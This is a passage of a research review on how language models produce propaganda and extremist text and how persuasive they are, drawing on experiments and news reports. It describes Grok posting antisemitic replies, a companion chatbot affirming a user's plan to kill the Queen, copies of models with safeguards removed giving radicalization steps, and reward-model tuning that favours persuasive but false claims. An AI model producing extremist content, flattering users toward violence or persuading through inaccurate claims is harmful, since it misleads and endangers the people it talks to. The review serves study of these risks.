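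The researchers thought a government with more money, more technical skill and fewer scruples could use such systems more fully than they had. They still did not expect GPT-3 to replace everyone in a disinformation operation, and Axios quoted their view that no existing autonomous system could do all the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency. Because GPT-3's writing blended in so well, CSET advised platforms to look for the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to work out who or what had written it.

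### Whether readers come to agree

Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, compared text from GPT-3 with propaganda that foreign operations had published. They identified a central claim in the propaganda on each of six topics, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US-Mexico border. They then measured whether Americans were more likely to agree with each claim after reading an article that argued for it.

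A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes the design. Each respondent first rated four of the six claims, selected at random, without reading anything about them, and these ratings formed the comparison group. The respondent then read an article on each of the other two topics, written by GPT-3 or by the original propagandists, and rated those claims. The researchers calculated both the percentage who agreed and an average score from 0 to 100. Because the same people gave ratings with and without an article, a respondent who tends to agree with everything raised agreement in both sets of ratings.

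GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive by these measures, and nearly as persuasive as the originals. The researchers had chosen the model and prompts but had not yet improved the articles by hand, so an operation could get similar results from GPT-3 with little effort.

Few respondents will have known anything about Saudi money for a border wall, so they had little reason to agree with the claim unless they had just read a news article reporting it. A large increase in agreement can therefore mean that people tend to believe what looks like a news report about something unfamiliar. An article of the same quality might not change their position on abortion or taxes. This may not limit a propagandist much, because a campaign can choose unfamiliar claims.

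The experiment also distinguished two ways a person can improve a model's propaganda. Someone fluent in English can edit the prompt, which changes what the model is likely to write. They can also curate the output by reading several articles and discarding the poor ones. Curation probably helps most with the lack of focus CSET had noticed, since an article that drifts from its main claim will persuade few people of it.

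Both kinds of human help made GPT-3 more persuasive. The policy brief reports that, with this help, its articles were on average at least as persuasive as the real propaganda. The abstract of *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* reports equal persuasiveness only "under certain conditions". Either version supports the argument that a campaign can save money by having people review a model's drafts instead of writing their own.

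Goldstein told Micah Hanks of the news site The Debrief that language models can write persuasive text, but that nobody should assume a real campaign works just because it uses AI. A campaign's wider effect would also depend on countermeasures.

### Newer models and repeated messages

Later researchers tested more models, but their comparisons quickly became dated. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reviews this work. The broadest study of single messages, by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2024, compared 24 models, the most advanced of which were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, both released that year. Most of the other studies in the review used one model or one family, often GPT-3. Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models in their own experiments, but in conversations rather than on single messages.

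The recognition tests cannot fill this gap, because once readers are guessing, a better model can lower their accuracy only a little further. Accuracy could fall below 50% if people found a model's articles more human than the real ones, and many individual participants in the GPT-3 test did score below that level. Persuasive effects have no such limit, so measuring them can still distinguish between two models that both pass as human. The largest GPT-2 brought only a small gain in credibility, which is a reason not to assume that persuasion grows in proportion to size, but this finding concerns a single family of models from 2019.

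Almost all of these experiments also tested only one or two exposures. In Goldstein, Chao and Grossman's design, respondents gave their opinion right after reading one article, before they could see a rebuttal or forget what they had read. CSET's respondents saw five messages, but Buchanan and his co-authors thought GPT-3's advantage was that it could produce far more than that. An experiment with one article cannot show how readers respond when they meet the same claim in many different voices.

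## Extremist text and radicalization

Newcomers to an extremist forum read posts from many people who agree with one another. In 2020, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested GPT-3 and concluded that it could write such posts, but they did not test whether the posts would persuade anyone. Later researchers have learned much more about how well models imitate extremists than about how the imitations affect readers.

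### The Middlebury tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, the institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism had already trained GPT-2 further on full-length manifestos, including those of white supremacist mass shooters. The training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, which the researchers chose to match the means of a group without state backing. The model's output was convincing, but all of it sounded like a manifesto, and a version trained on one ideology could not easily switch to another.

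GPT-3 largely removed these limits. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, found that a few examples in the prompt could replace those hours of training. They reported the model's first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid showing only the best results.

The researchers began by asking GPT-3 factual questions about extremist movements. It answered neutrally and mostly correctly, even on obscure points of the QAnon conspiracy theory. When they added three slanted examples, the model gave a believer's answers to the same questions, even on points the examples had not mentioned. The researchers were testing for ideological consistency, and the result worried them because the model combined detailed knowledge of a movement with that movement's bias.

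Researchers tested GPT-3 on forum discussions using threads from Iron March, a neo-Nazi site that ran from 2011 to 2017 and gave rise to several violent groups. GPT-3 could continue a thread in several distinct voices and invent topics that suited the site. It also wrote an appeal to join one of the groups, followed by a reply from an eager recruit. In other tests, it produced manifestos for several ideologies and antisemitic comments in Russian, which had more grammatical errors than its English text.

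Language models can produce extremist text because their training data contains it. *Beyond the pale* (2026) classed about 1 in 2,000 documents as extremist in a sample of such data. At that rate, a billion documents would include half a million extremist ones. The paper treats the rate as a lower bound, and as imprecise because so few documents qualified.

McGuffie and Newhouse judged GPT-3's output themselves, using criteria from research on online radicalization. They considered whether the text would strengthen a group's identity, whether it looked like activity in a large movement, whether it suited anonymous forums, and whether it passed on ideas and stories that influence how people feel and act.

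The paper presents the results as evidence of "radicalization efficacy", but its method cannot establish that. A text can have all these features without influencing any reader, and anonymity is more a feature of the forum than of the text. McGuffie and Newhouse suggested a survey on believability and effect as a next step. They also noted that machine-written posts might fail because extremists deeply distrust outsiders and may become suspicious of anyone they cannot verify.

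### Whether experts can spot the fakes

Stephane Baele and his co-authors tested whether a language model could imitate extremists, and summarized the work in a guide for CREST, a British center for research on security threats. Such imitation should be hard, because each movement has its own slang, references and habits of argument, and members quickly notice mistakes. Using only the time and skills that a real group might have, the researchers further trained a model on genuine extremist writing. It then produced thousands of texts in the style of American white supremacists, the Islamic State's magazines and forums for incels, men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships.

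Much of the output was junk that nobody familiar with the movement would have believed. Most of the rest became credible after someone who knew the jargon made small corrections, such as fixing muddled geography. A small part needed no correction. The model used insults for outsiders fluently and told convincing short anecdotes, but its longer texts drifted into nonsense, as GPT-3's did in CSET's disinformation tests.

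The researchers then surveyed academics who had published peer-reviewed studies of this kind of language. One survey used paragraphs in the style of an Islamic State magazine and the other used incel forum posts. In each, the experts had to separate the movement's writing from unrelated writing. They did not know that a machine had written some of the texts until a second task.

In the first task, the experts attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the Islamic State in 87% of their judgments, and the genuine ones in 86%. In the second task, they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers. The peer-reviewed version, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2024), concludes that the texts were highly credible and confused leading specialists.

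The 87% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because an expert who sees a paragraph full of Islamic State vocabulary and does not suspect a machine has every reason to attribute it to the Islamic State. The second task is better evidence, because the experts were looking for fakes and still could not find them reliably. Neither task measured the text's appeal, and even genuine extremist propaganda had presumably not recruited these academics, who had read a great deal of it for their work.

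CREST's guide also predicts that groups will use models unevenly. A movement that takes pride in its theology may not want a machine to write it, and would be embarrassed if outsiders found out that one had. It could publish only human-written text on its official website and fill an unofficial Telegram channel with generated posts.

### How recent chatbots respond

Developers now train chatbots to decline many extremist requests, with very uneven results. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six companies' models between August and October 2025, in more than 25,000 chats designed to resemble those of ordinary users. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), the models were better at rebutting old antisemitic myths than at countering extremist narratives in general.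 They did best on survey questions and worst when asked to summarize a document. Some summaries repeated the case for a hateful theory without any sign that it was false or harmful.

In one test that ADL described to the news agency JNS, researchers gave the models an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary with supporting talking points. A model scored well if it refused and explained why, and badly if it complied. Anthropic's Claude scored 80 out of 100 overall, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Google's Gemini 49, Meta's Llama 31 and xAI's Grok 21. These totals include answers about Jews and Zionism unrelated to violent movements, so they are a rough guide to how the models handle extremist text. The companies have since replaced many of the models.

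In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot with weak restraints, answered users of the social network X with antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Anyone on X could read the replies, so the audience was much larger than for a private chat. xAI, Grok's developer, removed posts and apologized. It said a change to the software around the model, in use for about 16 hours, had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

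Microsoft had a similar failure in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot on Twitter. According to CREST's guide, users taught Tay to praise Hitler, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. The company that operates Grok said the fault was in how it had set up the system. No extremist group had to find an audience or pay for the writing. The Grok episode is good evidence that a popular chatbot can spread such text quickly, but it does not show whether anyone who read the posts changed their views.

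Safeguards may also vary by language. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of test requests in Kazakh, found that GPT-4o refused only 8.8% of requests in the racist content category. The test identified refusals by keyword search, so a reply that argued against a racist claim in unexpected words could count as compliance. It also had no matching English results, so it is unclear how much of the low refusal rate is due to the language.

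Anyone determined to get extremist text can use a model without safeguards. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works with technology companies to keep terrorists off their services, published tests of 162 models. Most of its 627 questions were about planning attacks, but some were about drawing other people into extremism. *'Nazi coach on call'*, a report by the British radio station LBC, describes two downloadable models that refused to explain how to radicalize someone gradually. Altered copies with the safeguards removed answered in numbered steps. McGuffie and Newhouse had expected this in 2020, when they judged OpenAI's own controls strong and thought the main danger was copies without controls.

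### What extremist groups do with models

Tech Against Terrorism found more than 5,000 pieces of terrorist or extremist content made with AI in 2023, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in *Slik bruker terror- og ekstremistgrupper kunstig intelligens til å påvirke deg*. Neo-Nazi organizations, the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the armed wing of Hamas were among the most active publishers. Much of this kind of propaganda consists of pictures, videos and memes, so the total is not a count of machine-written text. Tech Against Terrorism often could not tell whether a group's members or sympathizers had made an item.

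More recent research finds that movements use the same tools in different ways. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) compare jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and people drawn to violence for its own sake. They report that much AI-generated material escapes moderation because platforms look for known names, slogans and open calls to violence. A post that only cultivates contempt for a group may contain none of these. *AI Extremism* (2024), from VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, likewise holds that nobody can draw a precise boundary between extremist communities and the mainstream.

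Evidence that extremists use AI operationally is now stronger than evidence that it helps them recruit. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and looks mainly at how AI helped people who were preparing violence. Former Boko Haram members described using chatbots to fight more effectively, in interviews reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. These cases are serious, but someone who asks a model for help with an attack has usually become an extremist already.

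### From available text to more extremists

A model's writing can increase the number of extremists only if it reaches people whom existing propaganda misses, or is more effective than that propaganda on the people who already see it. Some of these readers must then commit to extremism when they otherwise would not have. Evidence that extremists use models is therefore relevant, but is not enough to show that models increase their number.

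In *Radicalising And Recruitment* (c. 2024), Macdonald and Wells call producing propaganda only a first step, because only some of it gets past moderators and only part of that reaches its intended audience. Language models do help with production, including by overcoming language barriers. The Islamic State, for example, previously had trouble targeting some nationalities because it lacked the language skills. Millar (2026) cites researchers who found subtly different versions of AI-generated extremist content on dozens of platforms at once.

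Extremists produced large volumes of text before they had language models. At its peak, the Islamic State could post 40,000 tweets in a day through an app, and people decided what the tweets said, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *AI-Driven Influence Operations*. More text also does not bring more readers by itself, as Simon and Altay argue about misinformation. If a channel with 2,000 followers goes from 100 posts a week to 1,000, the same 2,000 people are choosing among ten times as many posts. Something like this seems to have happened with extremist songs made by AI. VOX-Pol's *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism* found them circulating on a small collection of sites where few users made or listened to them.

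The effect of exposure is harder to establish. The Atlantic Council's *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* says that seeing propaganda that justifies violence closely predicts whether a person will adopt extreme beliefs, and recommends that governments limit access to it. The propaganda may change people, or people who are already changing may look for it. The second explanation is plausible for older cases because, as the Atlantic Council notes, people used to have to seek out terrorist propaganda. It also argues that platforms now show such material to people who did not ask for it. If so, exposure would matter more than it once did, but measuring how much more would require comparing similar people who did and did not see the material.

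Radicalization involves more than accepting a claim. McGuffie and Newhouse use a definition from Denmark's security service, which describes a person in search of meaning who increasingly questions the existing order. The person adopts a black-and-white view of the world, builds an identity around it, feels personally responsible for changing things and becomes willing to use violence. An article can contribute to that worldview, but it is much less clear how it could give someone an identity or make them willing to use violence.

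Other people seem to play a large part in radicalization. McGuffie and Newhouse cite the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, who wrote that online communities can foster an "in-group love" that radicalizes members. Forum members reward extreme posts with attention and discourage dissent, so violent ideas come to seem normal. Personal contact matters too. Millar writes that in the early 2010s, Islamic State recruiters searched social media for isolated young men with grievances, then talked to them one by one about whatever was troubling them and offered an explanation for it.

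This is a reason to worry less about fluent propaganda in itself and more about machines that imitate human company. A forum full of invented members could make a lonely person feel part of a large movement, at almost no cost to its organizers. McGuffie and Newhouse considered this the most worrying use of GPT-3. The illusion might be hard to maintain for long, since a real movement can also offer meetings, friendships and shared risks, but a person could already be deeply committed by the time they noticed these were missing.

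Skeptics argue that the alarm exceeds the evidence. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a June 2026 article in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that models make propaganda faster and more accessible, but reports limited evidence that they change the nature of terrorism. According to the article, many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and reliable tools. But a free chatbot that writes fluently in any major language is now a cheap and simple tool, so that preference weakens the skeptics' case as models improve. Their doubts about recruitment are better founded. Radicalization is rare and slow, and research on online radicalization still consists largely of case studies, so even a real increase could go unnoticed for some time.

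### Conversation can draw people in or out

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can hold a conversation with a potential recruit. Macdonald and Wells considered chatbot recruiters "largely theoretical" when they wrote, and expected terrorists to run many crude bots in the hope that a few people would respond. Since then, LBC has reported that a self-described National Socialist gave an altered model a persona and sold access to it. This shows that someone is willing to offer such a product, but the report gives no evidence that it has converted anyone.

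A chatbot can also encourage violence without any extremist behind it. In 2021 police arrested a young man at Windsor Castle who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Терористите обработват децата ни чрез изкуствен интелект*, describes how a companion chatbot named Sarai had encouraged his fantasies of revenge and assured him that he was doing the right thing. Companion chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is dangerous when a user is planning a killing. This case alone cannot establish whether he would have gone to the castle without the chatbot. ICCT cites research arguing that the design of chatbots tends to reinforce radicalization more than reduce it.

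Developers choose to make a model agreeable through training and instructions, and they can also have it disagree with users. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 experiments, people who believed conspiracy theories became less convinced after a model argued with them. Some extremist movements depend on conspiracy theories, so weakening belief in a theory could remove one of the reasons people give for joining. It might have little effect on members who stay because of friends or anger.

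Other researchers have had models write replies to online hate. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) compared 360 generated replies with replies by trained staff of campaign organizations. Automated classifiers rated the two sets similarly on harmful language. This comparison is a useful safety check because an abusive reply could confirm an extremist's view of the enemy, but it does not measure whether hateful posters reconsider. CREST's guide proposes using bots to spread deradicalizing messages, or to flood extremist forums with convincing nonsense until members stop visiting. Flooding forums relies on the same deception as the propaganda, and could confirm members' suspicions of outsiders if they discovered it.

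A committed extremist has little reason to trust a chatbot built by a large technology company, but someone who has just seen a claim on a forum and wants to know whether it is true may well ask one. An ordinary chatbot can then answer the claim before a recruiter or other forum users do, but not if it only summarizes the claim without comment.

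## What makes a conversation with a model persuasive

A chatbot that argues with someone about a policy can answer their objections, adapt to what it knows about them, and produce evidence faster than they can check it. Comparing people who talked with a chatbot to people who did not shows that the conversation changed people's views, but not which of these abilities was responsible. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person to measure how much each one affected persuasion.

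### Three experiments on 707 issues

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and had 76,977 participants in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political position and explained their starting view in writing. Those who talked with a model could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

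The researchers used 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The 707 issues covered subjects such as health care, housing and immigration, and balanced liberal and conservative positions. With so many issues, one unusual topic could not determine the results.

Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use the rhetoric of parliamentary debate. Another was to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The last described all these methods and let the model choose.

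### Conversation and single messages

A conversation was more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41% (2.94 points) with GPT-4o and by 52% (3.60 points) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by 10 or slightly more.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to reply, because a nine-minute conversation also takes more time than a 200-word message and usually contains more material. In a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues for their 2026 comparison of leading models, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words per conversation. Some of the advantage could therefore come from reading more arguments, and a test against a 600-word article would help show how much. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that smaller recent studies had not found the same advantage for conversation.

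The researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment. Among those who had talked with GPT-4o and responded, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In the experiments with expert persuaders, about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months. The two results come from different models and participants, but both suggest that much of the effect fades and some lasts.

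### Size and post-training

Developers often measure a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its first pass over large amounts of text. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute went with a rise of 1.59 points in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The relationship is logarithmic:

difference in effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(ratio of compute)

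Doubling the compute therefore adds about half a point, and multiplying it by 100 adds about 3.2.

Larger models from commercial developers often have better post-training too, which could make size look more important than it is. To avoid this, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a set of freely available models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. The largest used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, which corresponds to a gap of nearly 7 points.

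Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes both zero and an effect as large as the one for all models together. There were few models in this group, and the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of their compute. The result is too imprecise to show that size stops mattering for the most advanced models.

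Post-training could matter more than a large increase in size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. By the formula above, getting that gain from scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute. The newer version also outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so could not tell which part of the post-training was responsible. A company may not know that an update has made its chatbot more persuasive unless it tests for this.

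### How a reward model chooses replies

The researchers also trained models to persuade, first by having them imitate more than 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This imitation added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the listener was already open to the argument, and copying the chatbot's side would not make the next listener equally open.

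Their reward model worked better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, for which they knew how much each person's opinion had changed, to predict that change from the conversation so far. At each turn, the model then picked the best of 12 drafts in the second experiment and the best of 20 in the third.

Suppose someone opposes a ban on new gasoline cars because they cannot afford an electric one. The chatbot drafts three replies: one expresses sympathy and moves on to air pollution, another gives prices for used electric cars, and a third dismisses the worry as exaggerated. The reward model might predict shifts of 3, 7 and −1 points in the person's opinion, so the person sees the reply about prices. The process repeats when they answer. The scores are based on what has persuaded people before, so a false price could score as well as a correct one.

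The benefit of this method depends on how much the drafts differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the average gain over sending a draft at random is:

gain = r × m × s

Here s is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the drafts, and r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the drafts' actual persuasiveness. The value of m is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so the extra eight drafts increase the gain by only about 15%. If the drafts are nearly the same, s is close to zero, and so is the gain, even with a perfect reward model.

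Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for Llama models, which Meta lets anyone download. It added only 0.63 on average for commercial models, which already had extensive post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation among replies to choose from.

The smallest Llama model in this test, with 8 billion parameters, went from an effect of about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use the method to avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Those people would still need a reward model, and the researchers built theirs on GPT-4o through OpenAI's training service, using tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A small group could run the chatbot cheaply but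 would find that data harder to obtain.

### Facts and information density

The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight. It was 2.29 points more persuasive than the basic instruction to persuade, while the next best was 1.37 points more persuasive. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, although both came from research on persuasion between people.

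Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the result to information density, the number of checkable claims per conversation. For each instruction, they calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). If a model makes 6 claims under one instruction and 14 under another, the second should be more persuasive by 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 points, about as much as the fact-based instruction added.

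That calculation would be equally accurate if the claims themselves had no effect on persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so they can conclude that the instructions caused the differences in persuasion. But they did not assign the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also make a model's replies longer, more confident or more relevant to the question. Length alone could produce the same averages if longer replies also happened to contain more claims. Isolating the effect of claims would require varying their number while keeping length, tone and relevance constant. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also uncertain, with an estimate of 0.76 and an interval from 0.05 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (a nearly perfect one).

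Other results from the study suggest that the number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. The reward model made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, they account for about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest must come from something else, perhaps claims that fit the person's objection better. The researchers estimate that the density of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the conditions they tested, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

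To measure the effect of the most persuasive combinations, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 26.5 points. The chatbots made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, four times the usual number, and a larger share of the claims were inaccurate.

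### When an instruction to use facts backfires

Chen and colleagues gave the same fact-based instruction to newer models and found no overall benefit. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total and covered whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The table shows how much each chatbot increased the percentage of people who supported its side, compared with people who had no political conversation.

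| Model | Date of experiment | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
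| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of the gains for Claude and Grok could be chance, because they are small compared with the standard errors, which were about 1.1 to 1.2 points in August and larger in November. The losses for OpenAI's models are less likely to be chance, because they are larger and appeared in both experiments. GPT-5's persuasive effect fell by almost half when it was told to rely on facts.

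This varies among OpenAI's models. In the British experiments, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o benefited more from the fact-based instruction than the older GPT-4o did. A prompt that helps one version of a model may therefore hurt a later one.

Chen and colleagues studied which strategies were associated with persuasion. They had one OpenAI model read sample conversations and propose persuasive strategies, and another rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 for each strategy. Urging the person to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest association with persuasion. Each additional rating point was associated with a shift of 0.38 on a five-point opinion scale. Using sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change, and openly rebutting the person was associated with less persuasion.

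GPT-5 urged action unusually often under the plain instruction, which is one possible reason it did so well. Telling it to concentrate on facts may have displaced what was already working. But the direction of cause is uncertain here too, since a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has begun to agree, or argue harder because the person remains unconvinced.

Differences between the experiments could also explain part of the disagreement. Many of the 707 British issues were probably unfamiliar to the people discussing them, so a new fact could change their views. Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years, and many participants will already have heard the main facts. The two teams also measured facts differently. One rated the prominence of sources and numbers from 1 to 5, while the other counted claims. The rating is less precise, because a conversation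 with 12 claims could receive the same rating as one with 25.

Lin and co-authors tested the role of facts in the opposite way, by forbidding models to use them in conversations about elections, and concluded that facts aid persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. These experiments suggest that factual claims often help a chatbot persuade, but they don't show that adding more always helps. A rule requiring accurate claims could therefore still leave a model like GPT-5 with effective ways to persuade people.

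### The dispute over personalization

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalizing a chatbot's replies made them slightly more persuasive. Many people worry about this practice, known as microtargeting, because a model could use personal data to find the argument most likely to work on each individual. The researchers tested three methods. They gave a chatbot the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and gave such data to the reward model that chose the replies. The data in the second and third methods included age, education, politics and trust in AI. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

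The 0.43 points measure the value of personal data on top of what people reveal in conversation, so the full effect of adapting to a person may be larger. The chatbots without personal data could still read everything the participant typed. Someone who says they cannot afford an electric car has told the chatbot more about how to persuade them than their age and education would.

Other studies that seem to show much larger gains measured different things. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), models wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. For example, one iPhone advertisement was for outgoing people and another for reserved people. Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, 30 of the 33 effects tested were in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically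 significant.

Most participants rated how persuasive the messages were or said how much they would pay, so the results reflect preferences and intentions more than changes in opinion. The effects were also weaker for money than for ratings. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similar results from research on conversations about charity, where changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

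The measured benefit of personalization also depends on what the personalized message is compared with. If people rate a general advertisement 5.0 out of 7, one that suits their personality 5.2 and one that suits the opposite personality 4.5, the matched advertisement beats the mismatched one by 0.7 points but the general one by only 0.2. Most of the experiments by Matz and colleagues compared messages for different kinds of people, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the effect came from mismatched messages doing badly. Only their last experiment compared personalized advertisements with general ones. Participants who saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip, but personalization produced no reliable gain for sneakers.

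Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in an experiment that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when tailored to people's demographic details. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that such details were too simple and that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the personalization was slight and that tailoring might work with better models or richer data. They defended using demographic details because political campaigns have this information but rarely know anyone's personality. They also pointed out that they had measured opinion change directly in a large experiment.

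The most frequently cited result on personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

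When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without that data. If 30% of people would end up above some level of agreement after debating a human, about 44% would after debating GPT-4 with personal data, and about 34% would after debating GPT-4 without it. The smaller advantage of GPT-4 without personal data over humans was not statistically significant.

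The 81.2% therefore reflects two changes at once, from a human to a machine and from no personal data to some. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nonetheless cites it as the gain from personalization. Measuring that gain requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data, a difference the original paper reported as significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that they had made a calculation error. With the error corrected, personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, but the interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07). They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization helped.

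Each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 debates, so the data are consistent with both a substantial benefit from personal data and no benefit at all. If the benefit is real, the format of the debates may help to explain it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, a chatbot has to pick one or two arguments, so a hint about which will appeal to the person could be valuable. In a longer conversation, it can try several and see which gets a response. The researchers suspect that personal data affected the choice of arguments, because GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without that data.

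The best current estimate is that giving a chatbot a few facts about a person makes it slightly more persuasive in political conversations, though good post-training helps more. This estimate may not hold for companion chatbots. Matz and colleagues gave models a single trait or value for each message, and the other researchers gave them a short list of facts and sometimes a written opinion. None of them tested a model that could draw on months of private conversations with the same person.

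## Models compared with human persuaders and campaign advertising

A campaign that already employs canvassers and buys advertisements has reason to replace them with a chatbot only if the chatbot is more persuasive or cheaper. Until early 2025, experiments found models and people about equally persuasive on average, but several large experiments since then have found models more persuasive.

### Rough parity up to early 2025

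Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared models directly with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and measured persuasion in different ways, from support for a policy to ratings of how effective a message seemed. The researchers therefore converted each result to a common unit, Hedges' g:

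g = (average for the model − average for the humans) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread, and the full formula for g includes a slight correction for small samples. The average g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, that average would put the models half a point ahead, and the top of the interval would put them a little over two points ahead.

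The results behind this average varied widely. About three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, format and topic together, models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated five such differences from only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. In the same analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

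The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The human persuaders may have been weak too, since people in such experiments usually earned nothing extra for changing anyone's mind.

### A quiz with money at stake

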